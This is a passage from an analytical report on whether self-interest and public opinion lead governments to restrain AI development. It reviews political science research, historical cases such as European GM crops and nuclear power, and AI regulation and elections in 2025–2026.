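where q₀ is the quality of life now and q₁ is its quality after a successful launch. If AI would double a poor man's quality of life, the limit is 50%. If it would improve a billionaire's by 2%, the limit is about 2%. Bostrom therefore expects self-interest to make people who are poor, sick or miserable prefer an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure.

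However, the well-off professionals in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey experiment had a weaker preference for safety than other respondents. They may expect to profit from AI, or to be able to protect themselves if it disrupts the economy. Most respondents were probably also thinking about ordinary regulation rather than whether to risk everyone's lives.

Profit matters most to people who think catastrophe is very unlikely. An investor who puts the risk at one in a million can ignore it and consider only the returns. But interests can also influence beliefs, which is a problem for the method. Haggstrom warns that intelligence doesn't reliably protect people from motivated reasoning, and thinks glory and ambition probably drive Anthropic's Dario Amodei more than money does. If an executive's ambitions have lowered his estimate of the risk, his sincere belief and his self-interest will predict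 the same behaviour, so an outsider won't be able to separate them.

### Losing control to machines or to rivals

If AI systems escaped human control, everyone would lose their safety, but powerful people such as heads of government would also lose their authority. One participant in the 2025 debate noted that societies spend heavily on preserving existing governments, and took this as a sign that they would resist losing power to AI. If so, officials who expect AI to become uncontrollable have a selfish reason to restrain it, even if they don't care about future generations.

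But slowing down may let a rival gain power. Suppose a leader sees a 30% chance that a rival will dominate her country if it slows down, and a 5% chance that AI will escape control. If it races, she expects the chances to be 20% and 10%. If she cares only about keeping power, she will race, because racing cuts her total chance of losing it from 35% to 30%. Another leader has the same estimates but considers losing control to AI three times as bad as losing to a rival, because it could kill everyone. His weighted risk is 30 + 3 × 5 = 45 for slowing down and 20 + 3 × 10 = 50 for racing, so he prefers to slow down.

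How long leaders expect to keep their positions also affects the estimates. A ruler who expects to stay in office for decades has more to fear from a distant loss of control than a president who must leave in two years. Company leaders can lose their positions more quickly. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. A chief executive who delays a model may fear that investors or colleagues will replace him with someone who would move faster, even if he would personally gain from waiting.

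Power could also produce a gap between elites and the public. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic feared that powerful people would make AI obey them and then permanently dominate everyone else. Others replied that machines would remove the economic reason for exploiting people, and that even selfish rulers might share some of their wealth if it cost them almost nothing. An official who expects to be among the rulers has less reason to fear this outcome than a voter who doesn't. But a legislator who expects a few AI companies to take power from governments has more reason to fear it than a voter does.

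### How well self-interest predicts opinions

Research on ordinary voters gives reason to doubt the method. The psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed this work in 1990 and concluded that self-interest usually has little effect on people's opinions about policy. Party, ideology and other long-held values tend to matter more. The main exceptions are policies with large and obvious personal effects. Smokers, for instance, oppose smoking bans and cigarette taxes much more than non-smokers do.

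Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban argue that such studies understate the effect of self-interest. Researchers often compare people with the same party and ideology, but people may have chosen their party partly because it serves their interests. If so, the comparison removes some of that effect. The objection is reasonable, but it makes self-interest harder to test, since almost any political loyalty could serve some interest.

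Evidence about wealthy people in technology is more relevant to AI. The political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed more than 600 technology entrepreneurs in 2017 and compared them with political donors and the public. The entrepreneurs tended to support higher taxes on the rich and more spending on the poor, which one would not predict from self-interest alone. They were also liberal on social questions and favoured free trade. But they were much more conservative about regulating business, a combination that was rare among other wealthy Americans.

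An analyst who relied on self-interest would therefore have predicted the entrepreneurs' views on regulation correctly, but not their views on tax. Broockman and his colleagues attributed the pattern partly to values that people bring to the industry. They found similar differences between computer science and biology students, most of whom had no company to protect. An entrepreneur may oppose AI regulation because he has long believed that governments regulate badly, and he might still oppose it after selling his shares.

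The study is a limited guide to AI in 2026. Respondents could tell a researcher that they supported higher taxes without having to pay them. Some prominent technology investors have also moved towards the Republicans since 2017. The typical respondent had founded an ordinary technology company, so the results are weak evidence about the few people who run the leading AI developers.

Together, these studies suggest that interests predict opinions best when the stakes are large, immediate and certain. A rule that would stop a company from releasing its next model creates such stakes for its shareholders. The prospect of longer life through superintelligence doesn't, because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or whether it will extend lives. An analyst can therefore put some weight on an executive's shareholdings when predicting his view of that rule, but should put very little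 on his age when predicting his view of a global pause.

Even the financial prediction will sometimes fail, as it did for the AI company employees who gave up valuable shares to speak about the dangers of AI. A better test would be to follow people whose financial interests change, such as founders who sell their shares or legislators who move to jobs at AI companies. If their opinions changed soon afterwards and those of similar colleagues did not, self-interest would be a likely cause.

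## How often policy follows majority opinion

An analyst who knew what every legislator wanted from AI would still have to estimate how often voters make legislators do something else. Political scientists have measured this for decades, mostly in the United States and on familiar subjects such as taxes, health care and guns. They disagree about whose opinions influence policy, but they mostly agree that new laws often fail to pass even when a majority of the public supports them.

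### Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups

The best-known study is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about specific changes in national policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with average incomes and among "affluent" people, meaning those at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change.

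Average citizens, affluent people and interest groups each seemed to influence policy when considered separately, since the government was more likely to adopt a change the more a group supported it. But when Gilens and Page put all three groups into one statistical model, the effect of average citizens shrank to almost nothing, while affluent people and interest groups kept most of their effect. The government adopted about 18% of changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. When 80% of all Americans wanted a change, they got it only about 43% of the time.

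The main difficulty with the model is that affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, examined the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of them and disagreed on the other 185.

| Who wanted the change | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, affluent against | 20 | 58 |
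| Affluent in favour, middle against | 40 | 67 |

The affluent got their way on 98 of these policies (53%) and the middle on 87 (47%), a difference that could easily be chance. The affluent succeeded more often at getting new policies adopted (37%, compared with 26% for the middle). Not all of their victories were conservative or good for business. For example, the government allowed the abortion pill RU-486, which most of the affluent supported and most of the middle opposed.

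The table also shows that opponents of change, whoever they were, won 125 of the 185 disputes, about two-thirds. Branham and colleagues attribute this to American institutions, which make it easier to block a law than to pass one. A public that wants new limits on AI therefore has the harder task, while an elite that prefers the present rules only has to prevent a change.

### Do ordinary people really have no influence?

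Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that a statistical shortcut made ordinary Americans look powerless. In earlier work, Gilens tried to separate the influence of different income groups by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Four invented policies show how this can mislead.

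| Policy | Poor in favour | Affluent in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 40% |

From A to B, and again from C to D, support rises by 20 points in both groups and the chance of adoption rises by 10 points. But the best-fitting straight line through all four policies rises with support among the affluent and is flat for support among the poor, so the poor seem to have no influence. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears in the combined data.

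Enns argues that the same thing happened in Gilens's data, and that the data therefore can't show whose preferences the government follows. He also finds that policy reflects the opinion of the public as a whole, even after allowing for the positions of business and other interest groups.

Some signs of inequality remain despite the paradox. Policies A and C have the same support among the affluent, but A is more likely to pass even though the poor like it less. The real data show a similar pattern. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman told Enns that this sounded close to what people already believed about the rich. Enns replied that officials could hardly be tracking the difference between two groups' opinions, so something else must explain the pattern. One possible explanation is that business groups lobby for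 many of the policies that the affluent happen to prefer.

These data are also of little use for studying the people who fund AI companies and election campaigns. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Enns and Gelman expect billionaires to have much more influence than such a family, but a study of the 90th percentile can't confirm that.

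Policy also responds unequally to income groups outside the United States. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a systematic review, reports that the published differences in responsiveness are smaller in the United States than in other developed democracies, the opposite of what theory predicts.

### Responsive but often wrong

In "The Democratic Deficit in the States" (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies across the American states. Most national polls include too few people from small states to measure opinion there, so they estimated each state's opinion from how different demographic groups answered national polls and how many people in the state belonged to each group. State law matched majority opinion 48% of the time, about as often as would be expected by chance.

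They also found that policy was highly responsive to opinion. This is consistent with the first result, because politicians can pay close attention to opinion and still require much more than a bare majority before they act. Suppose support for an AI testing law ranges from 52% to 70% across ten states, in steps of two points, and only states with more than 60% support pass it. Policy is then perfectly responsive, because the five states with the most support have the law and the other five don't. But a majority wants the law in all ten states, so policy is congruent with majority opinion in only half of them.

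State law followed differences in opinion more closely, and matched the majority more often, on issues that the press covered more. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirms the general deficit with newer data, but finds that it shrank somewhat on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were also more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large. On AI, this favours disclosure and testing rules over a mandatory pause, which has much narrower support.

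Individual legislators match their voters more often than state policy does. Matsusaka (2024) studied 32 laws in nine states where citizens had collected signatures to force a referendum on whether to keep the law. The referendum results showed what each district wanted without polling. Legislators sided with the majority in their district in 66% of 4,094 roll-call votes on these laws. Citizens seldom force referendums on uncontroversial laws, so legislators may side with their districts more often on routine business.

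### Why business wins when few people are watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained how salience, the attention voters pay to an issue, affects policy in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which an investor buys a company against its managers' wishes. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians gained nothing by mastering it and relied on what managers told them. Governments often left the details to working groups in which business was well represented. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed.

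By contrast, journalists covered executive pay heavily, voters were angry about it, and politicians could win support by attacking it. Managers still had their expertise and private access to ministers, but these helped them much less once politicians had to explain their decisions to voters.

AI's low salience in elections suggests that most decisions about it are still quiet in Culpepper's sense. A single law can involve both quiet and high-salience politics. Newspapers may report whether a legislature passes an AI safety bill, but few readers will follow the argument over how much computing power a model must use before the bill covers it. Culpepper's account predicts that companies will do better in the argument over the threshold than in the final vote, and a high enough threshold could exempt nearly every model.

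### Demand falls when governments act

Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model, from 1995, describes how public demand changes after a government responds to it. A thermostat calls for heat when the room is colder than its setting and stops when the room warms up. Wlezien argued that the public behaves similarly:

D = W − G

Here W is how much of a policy people want, G is how much the government provides, and D is the demand for more. American military spending is the classic example of D falling as G rises. In 1980 more than half of Americans thought the government spent too little on defence. By 1983, after large spending increases, only about a quarter did.

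A poll that asks whether AI should be more regulated measures D, the gap between how much regulation the public wants and how much it has (G). Suppose the public wants 8 units of regulation and has 2, so D is 6. If a new law raises G to 6, D falls to 2, although people want just as much regulation as before. A legislator who saw support for "more regulation" drop after the law might wrongly think that voters had stopped worrying about AI. If she repealed the law, that support might rise again.

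The model depends on people noticing what the government does. Wlezien and Stuart Soroka found that the public responds more clearly to policy on prominent subjects. On less prominent subjects, demand may stay high after a strict law because few people have heard of the law. Demand could also fall after a voluntary accord if people mistake it for a law. It will rise again if AI becomes more frightening, because that increases W.

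### What politicians think voters want

Some of the mismatch between policy and opinion may come from politicians honestly misjudging their voters, which is part of E, the error term, in the decision model at the start of this reference. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron measured such mistakes in 2012 and 2014 by asking 3,765 American state politicians to estimate support for various policies in their own districts. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their voters were, and Republicans made the larger errors. Republicans gave more conservative estimates than Democrats even when both were judging the same district.

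Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians were generalising from the people who contacted them, since Republican citizens were especially likely to contact politicians at the time. A later survey of senior congressional aides by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes supports a similar explanation. Aides often misjudged opinion in their district or state, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups made larger errors.

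Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and found that, like American politicians, they overestimated how right-wing voters were. This makes the unusual activity of American Republicans a less convincing explanation for the mistake, at least on its own.

These studies covered subjects such as guns, taxes and immigration, on which left and right have settled positions. Opinion on AI divides less clearly by party, so legislators might underestimate support for regulation if most of their information comes from technology companies, or overestimate it if they have just received hundreds of emails from a campaign for a ban. A pollster could test this by asking legislators to guess the result of a survey in their own district.

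If legislators are mistaken about what their constituents want, better information should change their votes. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in 2008, when the state's House of Representatives met to consider the governor's plans for spending a budget surplus, including a tax rebate. They polled thousands of voters and sent a randomly chosen half of the 70 legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their district.

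The experiment is strong evidence that public opinion can affect how legislators vote, because the information was assigned at random. But it covered one small legislature and one bill, about which many members had probably heard little from voters. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered 2,346 American legislators free access to estimates of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at them, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought. Sending a legislator one clear number before a vote may work better than giving her a website to explore. Even so, many legislators seem to have little interest in learning that they have misjudged their constituents.

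### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Most of this research covers ordinary policy, whereas restraining AI would mean holding back a technology that companies want to develop. Europe's treatment of genetically modified (GM) crops is one of the clearest cases in which a worried public got this kind of restraint. New GM crops needed official approval before anyone could sell or grow them in the European Union, and governments that opposed them could delay approval. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004.

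Public opinion probably did much to cause European governments' blockade of GM food. Support for GM food fell in many European countries in the late 1990s, soon after the British government admitted that people might have caught a fatal brain disease from beef it had called safe. British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products before the blockade was fully in place. They had no ideological reason to, and were presumably afraid of losing customers. But some governments also had an economic motive, because the restrictions protected European farmers from American competitors.

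The GM industry was weak in Europe, where very few farmers grew GM crops and food companies could switch to conventional maize and soya at modest expense. In the United States, about half of the soya crop was genetically modified by 2000, and a ban would have hurt many farmers. The EU still imported GM soya for animal feed because its livestock farmers depended on imported soya. Patients with diabetes also kept using insulin from genetically modified bacteria, and hardly anyone objected.

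The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had broken trade rules by delaying approvals of genetically modified crops. Even so, these crops remained rare in European fields.

### Nuclear power

Public opposition contributed to the decline of American nuclear power but was not the main cause, although the industry is often cited as another example of a technology that public fear stopped. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, many of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, while most Americans still supported nuclear power. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made reactors very expensive to build. Public opposition added to the expense through lawsuits and stricter safety rules. The reactors already running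 mostly stayed open for decades.

A legislature can satisfy part of a public demand before voters decide on the rest, as California's did in 1976. That June, Californians were about to vote on a proposal that could have closed the state's reactors. Days before the vote, the legislature passed milder laws that blocked new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Voters then rejected the stricter proposal by about two to one. The thermostatic model predicts this result, though many voters might have rejected the proposal anyway.

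Public opinion clearly changed policy in Austria. The government had finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf and wanted to start it, but about 50.5% of voters opposed this in a November 1978 referendum, and the plant never opened. Austria had no other reactors and could get its electricity elsewhere, so its loss was limited to the cost of the plant.

Germany relied much more on nuclear power. Its 17 reactors produced over a fifth of its electricity in 2010, and late that year Angela Merkel's government extended their operating lives. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline, and parliament later voted to close all the others by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

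The anti-nuclear movement had been strong in Germany since the 1970s, the Green Party had grown out of it, and an important state election was two weeks away when Merkel acted. Electoral pressure is therefore a plausible explanation. But Merkel, who trained as a physicist, said the Fukushima accident had changed her own view of the risk. Her decision would look the same whether she had changed her mind or given in to voters.

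### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s is the closest of these cases to a proposed AI pause. It called for the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with inspections to verify that both had stopped. Around 70% of Americans supported a freeze in polls. In June 1982, up to a million people demonstrated in New York, and that November voters approved non-binding freeze measures in eight of the nine states that voted on one.

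The House of Representatives passed a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected the idea later that year. President Reagan opposed a freeze and won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported one. Many voters must have favoured the freeze but voted for Reagan because they cared more about the economy or trusted him more on defence.

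The arms industry was well entrenched, with factories and military bases in many congressional districts, but the Soviet Union was probably the greater obstacle to the freeze. In a 1982 poll, most people opposed the freeze if either side could cheat without being caught. Many wanted mutual restraint but were unwilling to risk stopping alone, which is also the position of a leader in the assurance game.

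Historians disagree about whether the movement achieved anything indirectly. Reagan softened his language about nuclear war from 1983, Congress limited the number of new MX missiles, and in 1987 the US and Soviet governments agreed to eliminate their medium-range missiles. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, gives activists much of the credit. Others emphasise the role of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. Public pressure may have made Reagan more willing to negotiate, but the agreement also needed a Soviet leader who would accept it.

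### When public caution led to restraint

These cases differ in what would have happened if officials had done nothing.

| Case | If officials did nothing | Cost of restraint | Main foreign rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe | No new crops | Low | None, but trade pressure |
| Austrian reactor | It stayed shut | One finished plant | None |
| German reactors | They kept running | High | None |
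| Nuclear weapons | The build-up continued | High | Soviet Union |

Restraint was easiest where a product needed permission. A European minister who was worried about GM crops, or about voters who feared them, only had to withhold approval, while supporters of the nuclear freeze had to get Congress, the president and the Soviet Union to act. This fits the finding that opponents of change usually win. In the United States and Britain, a company needs no licence to train a more capable AI model, so delay and disagreement among politicians favour development. Under a licensing law, they would favour restraint, and that could matter more than the law's particular standards.

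It also helped that the restrictions cost Europe little, since few European farmers grew GM crops and farmers could still use the GM feed they needed. If AI follows this pattern, restraint will become harder as more businesses depend on the technology. Systems that nobody uses yet, such as superintelligence, may be easier to restrict than the chatbots people already rely on at work. AI companies will still resist, because their investors are paying for those future systems.

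Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that a government can close an entrenched industry, but it took an accident, an organised party and an upcoming election. The accident alone was not enough, since France kept its reactors after Fukushima. A serious AI accident might therefore lead to strict laws in a country where a party or movement has already prepared them, and to little more than an inquiry elsewhere.

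In the cases where a government clearly restrained a technology because of public opinion, doing so did not give a hostile power a military advantage. Austria's decision not to open the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant, for example, did not make the country easier to invade. Many officials think restraining AI could give a rival a military advantage, as restraining nuclear weapons could. If voters agree, their support for slowing down may depend on whether China slows down too.

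Four cases can't show how often public fear restrains a technology, especially since people remember these cases because the conflicts were fierce. Many people also feared radiation from mobile phone masts, but companies built them anyway. A fair estimate would require listing every technology that has ever worried a majority and counting how many of them governments restricted. That share would probably be lower than these cases suggest.

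## How much restraint governments have shown on AI, 2025 to 2026

Between July 2025 and early December 2026, American states made AI developers disclose more about their safety practices, hundreds of local governments blocked data centres, and the US government tightened controls on chips for China. None of these measures requires an American company to develop AI more slowly.

Governments can restrain AI in four ways. Limits on pace delay or forbid the development of more capable systems, and limits on use restrict what people do with finished ones. Transparency rules make developers publish information, report accidents or admit auditors. Siting rules control where companies may build data centres.

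| Act | What it restrains | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws on advanced AI | Transparency | Yes, with fines |
| Illinois law on advanced AI | Transparency | Yes, with audits from 2028 |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Transparency and safety | Yes, with fines |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | Use | Yes, but postponed |
| US controls on chips for China | Pace, in China | Yes |
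| Texas pause on data-centre permits | Siting | Yes, but with gaps |
| Local bans on data centres | Siting | Yes |
| White House accord | Transparency | No |
| US–China AI dialogue | Nothing yet | No |
| British superintelligence bill | Pace | Not passed |

Rules on where data centres can be built may slow American developers by making computing power scarcer, and the EU can remove a dangerous model from its market. But neither stops a company from training its next model elsewhere. Voluntary pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their work by weeks, which is longer than any delay these laws have required.

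### The fight over state laws

Much of the American argument has been about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote preserved states' freedom to restrain AI without imposing any new restrictions.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. It adds that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in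 June a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, drafted a bill with a shorter, three-year preemption period.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July on a statement that existing federal rules already override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

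None of these attempts had become a statute by early December 2026, but they may have weakened state laws. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC said the new version, which relies on notices to consumers, removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have caused the change, or Colorado's politicians may have wanted a lighter law anyway.

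### What the states require

California's SB 53 (September 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) both require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) compares them. Developers must report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours in California, and a safety incident within 72 hours in New York. The maximum fine is $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

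These fines are tiny for the companies that matter most. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes and $3 million in less than half an hour. Each developer also writes its own plan, so it can decide how much to promise. The laws may restrain developers more through publicity than through fines, because a company that breaks its own published plan would struggle to explain this to customers and courts.

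Illinois went further in July 2026. Its SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit for catastrophic risks every year from 2028 (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). Other states have taken smaller steps. In September 2026 California created an official designation for organisations that evaluate AI, but developers don't have to hire one. Connecticut started a pilot programme with up to five such organisations, and Virginia asked a commission to study the idea.

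Industry lobbying against AI laws has sometimes failed. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's Democratic governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union has the strongest legal power over the most capable models. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue in every quarter of a year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, hundreds of times the maximum in New York. The Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw a model from the European market. Withdrawal could reduce the profit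 from a dangerous model, though the company could still develop it and sell it elsewhere.

At the same time, the EU delayed some of its rules on how people use AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties on high-risk uses, which include recruitment and credit scoring, will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Neither the delay nor the ban slows the development of more capable models.

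In Britain, a private member's bill drafted by ControlAI and introduced by Alex Sobel would prohibit some AI development. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes the bill's target as systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or circumvent human authority. The bill would also restrict the steps that lead to such systems, punish offenders with large fines or prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Private members' bills very rarely become law without government support, and the government has already rejected the ban.

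### The president, the accord and China

President Trump has repeatedly refused to slow AI down. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Trump played down the danger and said he didn't want to lose America's edge over China (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

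Later that month, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord focuses on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves room for later regulation. Trump has described his approach as "self-policing". Zuckerberg and Huang both signed despite disagreeing with calls for a slowdown, which suggests that the accord required little of companies that did not want to slow down.

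Reports of what Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November differ by one important word. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while the AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist regulation". If he said "globalist", he was rejecting foreign control and might still accept an American law, whereas "robust" would mean he was rejecting strict rules of any kind. In both reports, he adds that he wouldn't allow anything to control or stifle the technology, which fits the broader refusal better.

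Trump's own administration had issued a binding rule a few days earlier. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that the rule extended licensing for advanced chips to data-centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they can't buy at home.

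The United States and China have not agreed on any shared limits on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, and to open a channel for discussing AI incidents. These talks may prevent misunderstandings after an accident and could lead to limits later.

### Data centres

Politicians moved fastest on data centres. In August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for them. A year earlier he had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the campaign group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and that officials responded by shutting down the automatic system that granted them.

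Abbott was not the only Republican to join the backlash against data centres. Elliott (2026), in *The GOP'S Data Center Panic*, describes Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida doing so less than a year after state leaders of every kind had competed for the centres with incentives. ABC News' *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (2026) reports the same shift among governors more widely. Trump was the main exception. Levy (2026), in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*, quotes him as saying that if he were a mayor or governor he "would absolutely want" a big data centre for the jobs and taxes.

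When several governors change position within months of an election, their private preferences probably haven't all changed. Electoral pressure explains the timing better, so some of them may drop the restrictions once voters lose interest.

Many local governments also restricted data centres. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before the November elections, a little over 1% of the about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. Levy reports that five of the largest technology companies still planned to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026. The bans will slow AI development only if they cover the few places with enough land, water and electricity. Such bans could come in Texas, which is on course to become the world's largest data-centre market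 by 2030.

### The elections of 3 November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The party also gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

AI came up in many of these campaigns, mostly through data centres. The Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both attacked their opponents, Abbott and Senator Jon Husted, over data centres and won. Data Center Watch, a project of a security consultancy, found that 32 of 34 winning governors supported stronger regulation of data centres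 and that 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) claims that the members of Congress most favourable to AI were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had rated every member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published (87%) were boosters. Testing the claim also requires the share of boosters among House Republicans who kept their seats. If that was also about 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than their Republican colleagues. The Senate figure is wrong, because Newsweek gives two of five defeated senators as 60%.

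Other evidence suggests that data centres mattered less than the campaigns implied. About a quarter of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress, well below the shares for corruption and the cost of living. CBS News found that most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area but voted Republican anyway. Abbott lost even though he had changed sides. In South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024 according to Miller and colleagues, Senator Darline Graham lost after advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". But the advertisements also accused her of neglecting the cost of living, and a national swing was helping Democrats.

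Advocacy groups have claimed a mandate from polls that can't support one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, that his group's poll just before the election found 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, but hardly anyone would ask for a candidate who opposes it. In a Demand Progress poll from December 2025 that used similar questions, 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans agreed that companies have too much influence over AI policy, as Common Dreams reported, but people can agree with that and still vote based on other issues.

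### What Congress has done since

The new Congress meets in January 2027, and its Democratic majority can't pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats need four Republicans even if they all agree. Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. To override a veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House.

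Some Republicans have supported limits on AI. Nathaniel Moran of Texas worked with a Democrat on the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain a way to shut them down and let federal officials intervene if a system was causing harm. John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed a similar duty in the Senate, which blocked his bill in September 2026. Senate procedure lets a minority stop most bills, so the block doesn't show what most senators wanted. Both bills would govern what happens when a system goes wrong, and a company could comply without slowing its research.

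After the election, Trahan began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act, the bill she and Obernolte had introduced in July. The original would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her outline of 19 November would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Lau and colleagues report that the outline would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. They bring the bill closer to what many Democrats want, but it may lose Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

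Politicians in both parties support some role for the states in governing AI. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties asked Congress in November to handle national and international risks and leave states room to govern how people use AI. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes a Republican Utah legislator who opposes even a three-year federal preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

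More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation in November. But some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI, which would take work away from their own committees. By 4 December, according to the Associated Press, members had not agreed on what to include in a final law. Of the proposals in the AP's report, only Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would permanently end a line of development.

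### What congressional aides expected

Few congressional aides expected a federal AI law. In a Punchbowl News survey, 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation in 2024 (16% of Democratic aides and 11% of Republican ones). Congress passed no general AI regulation that year. In a later Punchbowl News survey, 11% expected the Congress of 2025 to 2026 to pass a federal AI framework. It had not done so by early December 2026, with about a month left.

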